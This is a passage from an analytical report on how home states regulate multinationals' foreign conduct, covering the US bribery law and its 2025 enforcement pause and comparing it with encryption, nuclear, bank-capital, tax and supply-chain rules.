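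Host countries had more cases if they were more corrupt, had received more American investment, or had a financial regulator with an agreement to cooperate with the SEC. In most of McLean's calculations, such an agreement was associated with 1.6 to 1.9 extra cases, more than the average country's total. The number of cases did not clearly depend on whether the country was a democracy, was an American ally, or voted with the United States at the United Nations. McLean took this as support for the prosecutors' claim that they follow the evidence.

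His estimates are consistent with more political bias than that conclusion suggests. After he allowed for differences between regions, a country that agreed with the United States in half of UN votes had about one case fewer than a country that agreed in a fifth of them. The margin of error includes both no difference and a much larger one. With so few cases per country, a moderate political bias would be hard to detect.

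Tomashevskiy argues in *Economic Statecraft by Other Means* that the bias is real, and that FCPA prosecutions are often political and work as unofficial sanctions by discouraging companies from investing in countries that Washington wants to pressure. The studies of investment support part of this argument. They find that investment falls after a prosecution, but they don't show that prosecutors intended this. Many cases also start when a company reports itself, and prosecutors do not choose where that company paid its bribes, though they can choose whether to pursue it.

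*The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2023) finds that the chance of an FCPA action against a foreign company located in a senator's state more than triples before the senator's election, while comparable American companies in the same state see no such increase. Election timing has nothing to do with who paid bribes, which makes this a clever test of whether domestic politics influences enforcement. But the starting probability is very low, so the increase may depend on a small number of cases.

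*Do US Senators Manipulate the Timing of FCPA Enforcement Actions?*, a critique in Corporate Compliance Insights, calls the idea that senators arrange this timing "ludicrous" to anyone who knows how American government works. It is reasonable to doubt that a senator could do so, because investigations take years and senators do not control the Justice Department's calendar. But this objection does not explain the pattern Cohen and Li found. Prosecutors could be responding to the political season without any senator asking them to, or the pattern could be a coincidence.

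### Whether American cases make other governments act

The main statistical support for Griffith and Lee's theory is Kaczmarek and Newman's finding that countries enforced their own bans more after American cases against their companies. In the passage reproduced in *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (Farrell 2012), they report that a country's odds of bringing its first case were twenty times greater if the United States had already applied the FCPA to its companies. For a government with a 1 per cent chance of bringing a first case, that would mean a chance of about 17 per cent.

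Choi and Davis found, however, that American penalties fell disproportionately on companies from countries with strong anti-bribery institutions and agreements to cooperate with the United States. Those are the countries most likely to start prosecuting anyway, as Germany did with Siemens. Some of the twentyfold difference must come from this overlap.

Acorn and Allen later found that joint prosecutions produced no lasting increase in enforcement. This does not strictly contradict Kaczmarek and Newman, because a government may bring its first case under American pressure and then lose interest. That would fit the OECD's figures, which show that many countries have imposed a handful of sanctions and few impose them regularly.

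It may not matter much to companies whether their own government also enforces a ban. Christensen and colleagues found that companies from countries that had never actively enforced their own bans cut their investment in corrupt countries by 3 per cent, about the same as other companies did. They apparently did so because they feared American prosecutors. But this finding covers only parties to the convention. Only two of the 101 cases involving foreign companies in the data were against companies from other countries, so there is almost no evidence on whether prosecuting a Chinese company would lead China to enforce a ban.

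### Whether companies bribe less

Managers rarely answer honestly when asked whether they pay bribes. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky therefore used a list experiment in their surveys of foreign investors in Vietnam, described in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018). Half the managers, chosen at random, see a list of things companies do to get business. The other half see the same list with one extra item, paying a bribe. Managers say only how many items apply, not which, so none of them has to admit to bribery. If the average answer is 1.5 on the short list and 1.8 on the long one, about 30 per cent of the companies paid bribes.

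Jensen and Malesky compared survey answers before and after the OECD began its round of reviews of how well governments enforce their bans. Companies from the convention's member countries became less likely to bribe relative to companies from other countries. This is some of the best evidence that the convention changed behaviour, because it measures bribery rather than investment. But it comes from one host country, and list experiments need large samples to give precise estimates.

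*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021), by the same two researchers with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford, identifies a further difficulty with the comparison. It also uses data from Vietnam, and finds that companies outside the convention bribed more as enforcement against its members tightened. An outsider has more to gain from a bribe when its competitors can no longer match it.

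This changes how to read the earlier result. Suppose 20 per cent of companies in each group bribed at first, and the share then fell to 15 per cent among companies from member countries and rose to 25 per cent among the others. The gap between the groups is now ten points, but bribery by member countries' companies fell by only five. If the groups are the same size, there is as much bribery as before, and the companies that obeyed the law have lost business to companies that weren't bound by it.

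Brazys and Kotsadam, in *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?*, matched the locations of foreign investments with household surveys about corruption in host countries. Foreign investment reduced some kinds of local corruption where corruption had been high. Investment from countries that had joined the convention, or enforced it, generally reduced corruption no more than other investment. But households mostly deal with clerks and police officers, so the surveys could miss a drop in companies' bribes to ministers.

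## The 2025 pause in US bribery enforcement and its aftermath

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases. Congress had not amended the act, and the United States was still a party to the OECD Convention. The pause is therefore close to a natural experiment in changing enforcement policy without changing the law. However, the department was already moving its attention from corporate crime to drug cartels that month, so bribery cases would probably have fallen somewhat even without the order.

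### The order and the cases it ended

In Executive Order 14209, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that enforcing the act against Americans for "routine business practices in other nations" wastes prosecutors' time and "actively harms American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security". He argued that national security depends partly on American companies gaining advantages in critical minerals, deep-water ports and other infrastructure. At the signing, he said of the act, "It sounds good, but it hurts the country," according to Global Relay's *Trump halts enforcement of FCPA, directs AG Bondi to revise guidance*.

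For 180 days the department could not open an investigation or case unless the attorney general made an exception, and it had to review all its existing ones. Exporters with the same complaint in the 1980s had lobbied Congress to change the law, but Trump needed only his control over prosecutors to pause enforcement. His argument is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention, which bars economic motives for enforcement decisions. When Tony Blair's government stopped the BAE inquiry, it cited terrorism rather than economic interests.

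In its review, the department closed about half of its open FCPA investigations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It also dropped an indictment on the eve of trial and released several companies early from settlements. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* names five companies that benefited. Three are American (Albemarle, Honeywell and Stericycle) and two are Swiss (ABB and Glencore), so the relief also went to some of America's foreign competitors.

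Many of the specialists left. Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA* puts the Justice Department's FCPA unit at roughly a dozen prosecutors and describes the SEC's unit as effectively dissolved. The SEC brought no FCPA cases in 2025 or in the first half of 2026. Three more Justice Department prosecutors announced they were leaving in June 2026, although the department advertised for replacements that month.

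### The guidelines of June 2025

The pause ended two months early, on 9 June, when Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, issued the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). The head of the criminal division, or someone more senior, must now approve every new investigation. Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether:

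- the bribery has links to a drug cartel or another international criminal organisation;
- it deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete, or cost them money;
- it threatens national security, for example because it involves defence or critical infrastructure;
- it is serious, with large bribes, elaborate concealment or obstruction of justice, rather than small courtesies;
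- a foreign authority is willing and able to prosecute it instead.

The criterion about American competitors favours American companies in practice, although Blanche wrote that prosecutors should not single out companies by nationality. If a French company bribes a minister to beat a Texan rival, prosecutors have an identifiable American victim, but if the Texan company pays the bribe, they need some other reason to act. Under the competition-neutral strategy that Brewster described, both bribes would have been equally good targets.

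The department applied this reasoning openly in the case of Gautam Adani, an Indian billionaire. Prosecutors had charged Adani and others in 2024 over an alleged scheme to pay Indian officials about $250 million so that state buyers would take solar power at above-market prices. In May 2026 the department asked the court to drop the charges. According to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), it argued that the conduct had no effect on American companies, did not involve national security and had already been under investigation in India. Indians would have borne most of the cost of overpriced electricity, and the guidelines give that harm little weight. The guidelines therefore make the theory's first condition, harm at home, part of prosecution policy.

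### Cases brought since the pause

WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* counts seven Justice Department actions in 2025, two of them against companies, and one formal decision not to charge a company that gave up its profits. That is the lowest total since the firm began counting in 2010. In Trump's first term, the department averaged more than 40 actions a year.

Between the guidelines and November 2026, the department publicly charged or settled with at least five companies, two American and three foreign.

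| Company | Home country | Alleged bribery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Mutual | United States | $1.47 million to officials at six Indian state banks | August 2025: no charge, gave up $4.7 million |
| SGO, parent of Smartmatic | Britain | More than $1 million to a Philippine election official | October 2025: indicted, contesting the case |
| Comcel (TIGO Guatemala) | Guatemala, with a parent in Luxembourg | Monthly cash to members of Guatemala's Congress | November 2025: deferred prosecution, $118 million |
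| Balt | France | Payments to a doctor at a French public hospital | March 2026: no charge, gave up $1.2 million |
| Scoular | United States | Payments to Mexican border officials | July 2026: deferred prosecution, $10.2 million |

The foreign companies have paid about $119 million and the American ones about $15 million, but nearly all of the foreign total comes from Comcel. Five cases are too few to show whether prosecutors now favour American companies. They are also weak evidence about current bribery, because at least four concern bribes paid before 2023. Comcel's parent first reported possible bribes in 2015. The department closed that inquiry in 2018 and reopened it in 2020, after learning that some of the cash came from drug trafficking.

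Some of the cases fit the new priorities better than others. Comcel's case was linked to drug money, and A&O Shearman's *FCPA settlement tied to cartel bribes at U.S./Mexico border* makes a similar connection for Scoular. Liberty Mutual's payments to Indian bankers have no obvious connection to cartels, national security or an injured American competitor, yet the department still took the company's profits.

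Smartmatic, which makes voting machines, is the first company the Justice Department has indicted under the FCPA in 15 years, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026). Its parent has asked the court to dismiss the case as selective and vindictive, arguing that the government is punishing it for defending its part in the 2020 election and for suing Fox News and allies of the president. Prosecutors reply that career staff began the investigation in 2018, and that they indicted the company only after settlement talks failed. Both accounts could be partly true, since the decision to charge could have been selective even if the investigation was honest.

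Prosecutors have been more active against individuals. Juries convicted Carl Zaglin, an American supplier of police equipment in Honduras, in September 2025, and Charles Hunter Hobson, a former coal executive who bribed Egyptian officials, in February 2026. In October 2026, Asante Berko, a former Goldman Sachs banker, failed to overturn his conviction for bribery in Ghana. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* reports that two more executives pleaded guilty that month, one over aircraft maintenance in Latin America and the other over printing contracts in Brazil. Most of these cases began under earlier administrations. The first new FCPA indictment after the pause, against the Texas-based businessman Ramón Rovirosa, led to a conviction in December 2025. The judge threw it out in April because prosecutors had not called the translators of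 key messages as witnesses, and the department has appealed.

In November 2026 the department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023, which applies to the officials who take bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) describes the charges against Ada Serrano, formerly Honduras's consul general in Atlanta. A Tennessee company allegedly paid Serrano to give its clients appointments at the consulate, and allegedly charged each client about $300 to cover its service and the bribe.

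Prosecutors charged the foreign official but have not publicly charged the American company that paid. That looks like shielding, but WilmerHale suggests other explanations, namely that the company may have cooperated, that charges may still follow, or that the payments may count as "grease", which the FCPA allows and the newer act does not.

### Share prices on the day of the order

*Making Bribery Profitable Again* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025) estimates how investors reacted to the order, using the share prices of 261 companies that trade in the United States and had previously faced an FCPA investigation or case. The study predicts each company's return on 10 February from the returns of large companies with no FCPA history, based on how their shares had moved together in the preceding weeks. The estimated effect of the order is the difference between the actual and predicted returns.

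Past targets gained 0.69 percentage points more than predicted that day, worth about $160 million to the average company and $39 billion to the whole group. The 12 companies under a disclosed investigation gained an extra 4.2 points by the end of the week. Crippa and colleagues also examined 236 companies that resembled the past targets in size, industry and foreign operations but had never faced an FCPA case. Those companies gained nothing unusual from the order.

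This comparison makes it less likely that other news caused the gains. Trump also raised steel and aluminium tariffs on 10 February, but those should have affected similar companies in both groups. The comparison also counts against Trump's argument that the act burdened American business in general. If investors had expected all multinationals to save on compliance or win more contracts, the companies with clean records should have risen too. The biggest gainers in market value included Toyota, Siemens and HSBC, so an order meant to help American companies beat foreign rivals also helped some of those rivals.

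The size of the gain is harder to explain. The average FCPA penalty is about $150 million, so $39 billion is roughly what investors would have gained if all 261 companies had been certain to pay an average penalty and Trump had then cancelled it. Most of the companies were not certain to pay one. Investors may also have counted avoided legal fees and future profits from bribery, or the estimate may be too high. Using a second method, the same study estimates an average gain of $6.5 billion per company after a month, or about $1.7 trillion for the group, which is far too much to attribute to one enforcement policy. The one-day result is more believable, but it measures what investors expected, not how much companies bribed.

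### Europe and other governments

In March 2025, the month after Trump's order, authorities in Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint task force on international bribery. Arnold & Porter found that by January 2026 they had not disclosed any coordinated case, though each country was still pursuing its own. In May 2026 Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years, with the defence company Ultra Electronics, which agreed to pay nearly £15 million over contracts in Algeria and Oman.

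EU governments also adopted a directive in April 2026 that gives member states common definitions of corruption, sets a minimum level for their maximum penalties and requires each to have specialised anti-corruption units. A German bill would raise the maximum fine for a company whose manager deliberately breaks the law from €10 million to €40 million. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees such developments as a sign that Europe is committed to anti-corruption norms even without the United States.

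American authorities had brought roughly three-fifths of the world's past cases against companies, so Europe would have a lot to replace. The Ultra investigation took about eight years, and EU members have until 2028 to put the directive into national law. Miller & Chevalier add that the head of the Serious Fraud Office has retired unexpectedly, and that disputes between Washington and its allies may disrupt the exchange of evidence. European prosecutors may need bank records from the US as much as American prosecutors once needed records from Europe.

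Governments outside Europe are also acting against bribery. Brazil settled with a Swiss maker of banknote-printing equipment in October 2026, for about R$69 million. China published a draft law in August that would cover bribes its companies pay abroad. Morrison Foerster's *China's Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) notes that the draft would also prohibit helping foreign governments enforce their anti-corruption laws inside China. If China passes the law and enforces it against its own exporters, the main American complaint about unregulated rivals will be much weaker.

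Meanwhile the United States has criticised other countries for leniency. When it imposed the 25 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2026, it gave as one reason that Brazil does too little to combat bribery, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026*.

### Whether earlier enforcement overreached

The administration denies that it has abandoned the FCPA. It says prosecutors had stretched the law to cover ordinary business conduct and foreign disputes that had little to do with the United States. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ FCPA Guidelines End the Enforcement Pause* reports that Matthew Galeotti, then head of the criminal division, defended the guidelines as "common-sense principles" under which conduct that genuinely affects Americans can still lead to prosecution. Blanche told lawyers in December 2025 that the department would pursue corruption that harms American interests,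 whatever the offender's nationality.

Parts of this argument are reasonable. American prosecutors did claim jurisdiction over foreign companies with only thin connections to the United States, and honest companies paid heavily for compliance. It can also make sense for a government to leave an Indian scandal to Indian courts if those courts will deal with it.

The claim about competitiveness is weaker. Trump's order cites no contract that an American company lost and no prosecution of a routine practice, and the FCPA already allowed grease payments and genuine business expenses. Christensen and colleagues had found no clear disadvantage for American investors relative to those from other rich countries. Blanche's own guidelines state in a footnote that the most significant cases were "overwhelmingly brought against foreign companies", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law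 handicaps Americans. The complaint is stronger where the rival is Chinese, but narrower guidelines could have addressed that without a general pause.

### How much of the constraint survived

The pause can be read as evidence that a home state's commitment lasts only as long as its executive wants it to. The number of cases strongly supports this reading. One order stopped new cases for four months, and enforcement has not returned to its earlier level. Trump had called the FCPA a "horrible law" before he first became president, yet his first administration enforced it heavily. Enforcement had therefore depended less on presidents agreeing with the law than on their leaving prosecutors alone. *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) concludes that the pause and the staffing cuts weakened both American enforcement and American leadership against corruption.

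The other reading is that the treaty, foreign prosecutors and the statute of limitations kept most of the constraint on companies in place. The treaty is the weakest of the three, since it did not prevent the pause and the OECD can only criticise. Foreign prosecutors matter more, but mainly to companies within their reach. Siemens can still be prosecuted in Germany, but an American company with little business in Europe now faces much less risk of prosecution.

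American courts have shown some resistance to the Justice Department dropping charges. In the Adani case, Judge Nicholas Garaufis granted the request to drop the fraud charges but twice refused to dismiss the remaining charges against other defendants without better reasons. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for September 2026* reports that the department has asked an appeals court to overrule him. But a judge can refuse a dismissal only after prosecutors have filed charges. No court reviewed the investigations that the department closed in 2025, and no court can make it open new ones.

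The statute of limitations for a bribery offence is generally five years, so a company that paid a bribe on the day of Trump's order could face charges until February 2030, about a year after the next president takes office. A year is short for an investigation that depends on foreign evidence, though prosecutors can get extra time while they wait for it. In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill to extend the period to ten years. Under the bill, the next administration would have its whole term to prosecute the same bribe, although the extension would expire eight years after the bill became law.

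## Other home-state controls on multinationals compared

The bribery ban alone cannot show which of the five conditions matters most, because several changed together. Six other rules on companies' foreign business are useful comparisons because their outcomes differed so much. The US nuclear export law and US bank capital rules are still in force, and rival countries adopted similar rules. The American limits on exporting encryption and hazardous goods collapsed. The minimum tax on multinationals and Europe's supply-chain duties survive, but governments have narrowed them.

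### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War the US government classed almost all encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence for each customer. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the export rules also weakened products sold in the United States, because few companies wanted to build one version for Americans and another for everyone else.

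The government limited the length of the key, which is measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. For years the general limit was 40 bits, with exceptions for banks and American subsidiaries abroad. In December 1996 the government raised it to 56, which made a message 65,536 times harder to break. But 56-bit keys were still weak, and by 1999 a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers had broken one in less than a day. Companies could export stronger products if a third party held a spare key that police could obtain, an arrangement called key recovery.

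These limits existed to protect Americans. Security agencies feared losing their ability to read the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and drug traffickers. Foreign customers got worse protection as a result. The limits controlled access, like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

Nobody measured the cost to companies well. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast that the American economy would lose $35–96 billion by 2002, but its figure included slower growth across the internet economy as well as lost sales. The Congressional Research Service (2000) expected only a moderate rise in exports from bills that would loosen export controls. Licence refusals are a poor measure of the cost, because companies probably lost more from products they never built and customers who never asked. In the 2000 fiscal year, when the rules were already looser, the government refused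 nine applications worth about $3 million and approved 842 worth $1.9 billion, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

The German company Brokat shows how such losses could spread beyond encryption. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in an American web browser, and won half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes the example from a 1998 advisory report to the US government.

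Hoffman and colleagues also surveyed foreign encryption products and found 805 from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. An industry lobbying group helped pay for the survey, and a list of products does not show how many people used them. Officials replied that strong foreign products were not widely used. President Clinton had also anticipated the argument in his order of November 1996, which said that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. Evidence about foreign products therefore had little legal force, and companies had to use it to persuade Congress and the public.

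Network Associates showed how easily the work could leave the country. It owned Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program too strong to export. American law allowed the export of printed books, so a Swiss company wrote its own version of the program from a published book, without technical help from Network Associates. A Dutch firm sold that version under the same name.

Washington tried to persuade its rivals to adopt similar policies. In 1997 it asked the OECD to endorse key recovery, but the OECD's final recommendation went against this, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. Washington had more success in December 1998 with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls. Members agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, but each government still decided what to license. In June 2000 the European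 Union announced that it would end controls on exports within its borders and to close partners. Washington announced similar changes the next month.

By then the United States had already abandoned most of its own limits. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a technical review. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, attribute the change to several pressures. The internet had created large demand for encryption, and volunteers around the world were writing software that no exporter controlled. The armed forces wanted to buy secure commercial products, which companies would not build unless they could export them. The government also risked losing in court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the controls on publishing encryption code violated freedom of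 speech, though the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that other courts had disagreed.

Electoral politics probably also helped. A bill to loosen the controls had 257 sponsors in the House, a majority but short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau worked for a computer company and disliked the controls, so they may give too little weight to the security agencies' case. But their account makes it unlikely that surveys of foreign products alone changed the policy.

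### Nuclear exports and the suppliers' group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it had made with Canadian and American technology. The U.S. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* called the spread of such devices "a grave threat to the security interests of the United States". The act made nuclear exports depend on "full-scope safeguards", which meant that a customer without nuclear weapons had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all its nuclear facilities, including any it had built itself or bought elsewhere. Under the weaker rule that most exporters used, a country could run an American reactor under inspection and build a bomb at another plant that was not inspected.

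American companies had been losing ground in reactor exports before the 1978 act, so the act cannot have caused most of the decline. *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980), a report by the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, says that their share of reactor exports outside the Communist countries fell from 86 per cent in 1970–1973 to less than half in 1974–1979. Foreign manufacturers had taken over their own home markets and begun to compete abroad, sometimes with technology they had bought from Americans.

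A year later, GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) still could not determine what the act had cost exporters, but concluded that they were at "some disadvantage". The government issued most minor licences on time but was late with the vast majority of major ones, such as those for reactors. Foreign buyers also worried that Washington might tighten its terms after they had committed to an American design. GAO nonetheless recommended keeping the law's main provisions, and Congress kept them. Decades later, the law firm Pillsbury found that the American system was still in many respects slower and more restrictive than those of Russia, Japan, South Korea and France.

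The United States had started looking for partners before it passed the law. In 1974 it invited the other main exporters, including the Soviet Union, to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 1977 fifteen governments had agreed on a list of goods they would sell only under safeguards. They could not agree to require full-scope safeguards, and the group then stopped meeting for more than thirteen years.

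Accounts differ on why. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, blames the commercial interests of some exporters. He was a Polish diplomat who had attended the early meetings and chaired the group in 1992. Stewart (2025), who used British archives for *Finally a functional regime*, puts more weight on France. French officials objected to a formal club of suppliers, disliked tying exports to a treaty that France had not signed, and expected developing countries to resent the group. Stewart adds that President Carter turned his attention to the reprocessing of spent fuel and pursued that issue in other forums. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can more easily keep to a principle when doing so also wins it contracts. But France was willing to give up some business, since it canceled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1977.

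Britain faced the same problem on a small scale in 1978. Pakistan was buying inverters, electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses that can also drive uranium-enrichment centrifuges. A British trade official doubted that a ban would work and worried that it would harm other trade, but accepted that there was no other practical way to stop the sale. Britain imposed the control and then approached five other countries whose companies made inverters, including the United States and West Germany. Without regular meetings of the suppliers, other governments followed slowly and unevenly.

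The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme around the time of the 1991 Gulf War revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq had bought much of its equipment from companies in member states. France was also preparing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports. Canada, Australia, Sweden, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Japan and Germany had already adopted the rule separately, though Strulak dates Japan's adoption only to 1989 and Germany's to 1990.

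Supplier countries still made exceptions after agreeing on the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) records that Russia and then China sold nuclear equipment to India and Pakistan, neither of which had full-scope safeguards. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India. But by then the American law had lasted thirty years, and for fourteen of them a major competitor had refused to adopt its central requirement. A home state can evidently keep a costly rule for a long time, even if its rivals don't adopt it, when it thinks its own security is at stake.

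### Bank capital and the Basel accord

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before depositors and other lenders do. More capital makes the bank safer but lowers the owners' return on lending. Suppose a loan of $100 million earns $600,000 a year after costs. A bank that must hold $6 million of capital against it earns a 10 per cent return, and a foreign rival that needs only $3 million earns 20 per cent. The rival can therefore halve its profit on the loan to win the customer and still match the first bank's return. The dilemma in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein 1989) is the resulting choice between safe banks and competitive ones.

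The United States faced this choice after Mexico and other Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts in 1982. Large American banks had lent them so much that widespread defaults could have ruined the banks, and Washington wanted Congress to provide more money for the International Monetary Fund. Many legislators saw the funding as a bailout, and in return for it Congress tightened bank supervision. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 strengthened regulators' power to set minimum capital and, according to GAO, required them to examine each bank's exposure to risky countries and consider that risk when judging its capital.

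Congress feared harm at home, because American depositors, borrowers and taxpayers would suffer if the banks failed. But the banks complained that foreign competitors, especially the fast-growing Japanese ones, could operate with much less capital. Congress had partly anticipated this complaint. Saylor Academy's *Bank Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that one purpose of the 1983 act was to get regulators to raise capital standards in several countries together.

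Even comparing bank capital across countries was hard. British banks' capital rose suddenly to 7.4 per cent of their assets in 1969, mostly because they disclosed previously hidden reserves, according to *How banking crises drive capital regulation*. In January 1987 the US regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal to define capital the same way in both countries and require more of it for riskier assets.

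The United States and Britain controlled access to New York and London, where any bank with global ambitions needed an office. If they applied their joint standard to foreign banks there, a Japanese bank would have to meet it even though its government had no say in the terms. This gave other governments a strong reason to negotiate. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. A $100 company loan counted in full and needed $8 of capital, while a $100 home mortgage counted for half and needed $4. Japan won permission for its banks to count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

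The committee's standards are recommendations with no legal force, but Congress monitored how other countries applied them. GAO (1991) reviewed the accord's implementation, and a 1991 law required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to compare foreign capital standards with American ones. The resulting report (Federal Reserve Board, 1992) also covered the standards for foreign banks operating in the United States. Governments have revised the accord several times since, and its successors still set minimum capital standards for large banks.

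American exporters waited twenty years for a treaty against bribery, while American banks waited five for an accord on capital requirements. The United States and Britain could make a stronger threat in banking, and every government involved feared that its own banks might fail. The accord may also have appealed to Congress because it raised costs more for Japanese banks than for American ones, which already had to hold more capital.

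### Hazardous goods banned at home

When American regulators banned a product as dangerous, its makers could often still sell it abroad. In 1977, for example, the government banned children's pyjamas treated with Tris, a flame retardant suspected of causing cancer, and companies then exported some of the unsold stock.

Carter issued an order on such exports on 15 January 1981, five days before he left office. He told agencies to improve the warnings they gave foreign governments, and allowed the Commerce Department to require export licences for a short list of extremely hazardous goods. President Reagan revoked the order on 17 February in *Executive Order 12290* (Reagan, 1981), giving only one reason, that export law should impose "the minimum regulatory burden". Carter's order lasted 33 days, too short a time to cost companies much, so its revocation reflects the costs Reagan's administration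 expected and the administration's general dislike of regulation.

Rival exporters had not agreed to similar limits, so a chemical company in West Germany or Switzerland could have taken the business. The order also did little for Americans, because the ban at home already protected them, so *h* was close to zero in the game between two home states. Campaigners tried to change that by arguing that banned pesticides came back to the United States on imported fruit and vegetables, which they called a "circle of poison". But bills to stop the exports failed in Congress in the early 1990s.

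Exporting countries eventually agreed on a milder rule. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires them to respect an importing country's decision on whether to accept listed chemicals. The United States signed it but has never ratified it. Most products covered by American notice requirements can still be exported once the exporter or the government has warned the authorities in the buyer's country.

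### A minimum tax on multinationals

Companies can reduce their taxes by recording profits in countries with low rates. Before 2017 the United States taxed its multinationals' foreign profits at up to 35 per cent, but usually only when they brought the money home, so they kept much of it abroad. A December 2017 tax law ended most of the tax on bringing profits home and cut the corporate rate to 21 per cent. It also imposed a minimum tax of 10.5 per cent on much of companies' foreign profits, to discourage them from moving even more profit abroad.

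Congress's tax staff expected the minimum tax to raise about $112 billion over ten years. Companies accepted this cost as part of a law that saved them far more. Profit shifting harmed the United States itself, because each dollar of profit moved to Bermuda reduced American tax revenue. The United States was again acting alone, since no other major country had a similar tax.

The American tax averaged a company's foreign profits across countries. Suppose a company earns $100 million in Germany, where it pays 30 per cent, and $100 million in a tax haven, where it pays nothing. Its average rate is 15 per cent, high enough that it owes the United States nothing more. In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed through the OECD on a stricter design, under which a large company owes at least 15 per cent in each country separately. The same company would owe up to $15 million on its profits in the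 haven, depending on how many staff and buildings it had there.

The OECD rules also give governments less to gain by staying out. If a company's home state does not collect the missing tax, other countries where the company operates can collect it instead, so the home state loses revenue to them and its companies pay the tax anyway. The bribery convention has no comparable provision. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea were among those that adopted the OECD rules, and most of the early adopters' rules took effect in 2024.

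Congress did not adopt the OECD rules for a 15 per cent global minimum tax. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. House Republicans then proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt multinationals with an American parent from the main cross-border charges, and Congress dropped the proposal. The wider OECD group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. Host states can still tax American multinationals' local profits up to the 15 per cent minimum.

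The United States kept its own minimum tax, which raised revenue for the American treasury. In July 2025 Congress set the rate at 12.6 per cent, higher than before but lower than the 13.125 per cent due to apply from 2026, and removed an exemption for part of the profits. But the United States shielded its companies from the rules that let foreign governments tax those companies' profits elsewhere, even though their rivals were already paying.

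### Duties to check supply chains

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. The disaster helped French campaigners and legislators pass a "duty of vigilance" law in March 2017. French companies with more than 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses and environmental damage by their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. A company can be liable for harm that a proper plan would have avoided.

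The victims were almost all foreigners, so the law is close to the opposite of the encryption limits. It has probably cost companies little and, like the early bribery ban, it left them with little to fear. France's Constitutional Council struck out the proposed fines before the law took effect. No government agency enforces the law, so campaigners and trade unions must go to court themselves. A court first ruled on the merits of a company's plan in December 2023, in a case against the French postal service.

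French companies could still complain that their competitors had no such duty. Germany passed its own law in 2021, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024 that covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. It also covered foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU, so an American retailer would have had the same duties as a French one. Governments could set the maximum fine at 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or higher. Griffith and Lee's theory predicts this sequence, in which a national law is followed by a wider one that also binds competitors.

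The EU then weakened the directive before any company had to comply. In early 2025 the European Commission proposed weaker duties to make European industry more competitive. That May, Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the EU to drop the directive. The US government also pressed for changes, and Qatar threatened to stop selling gas to Europe. The final version, adopted in 2026, covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It removes the EU-wide rules on civil liability, lowers the cap on fines to 3 per cent, and delays the duties until 2029.

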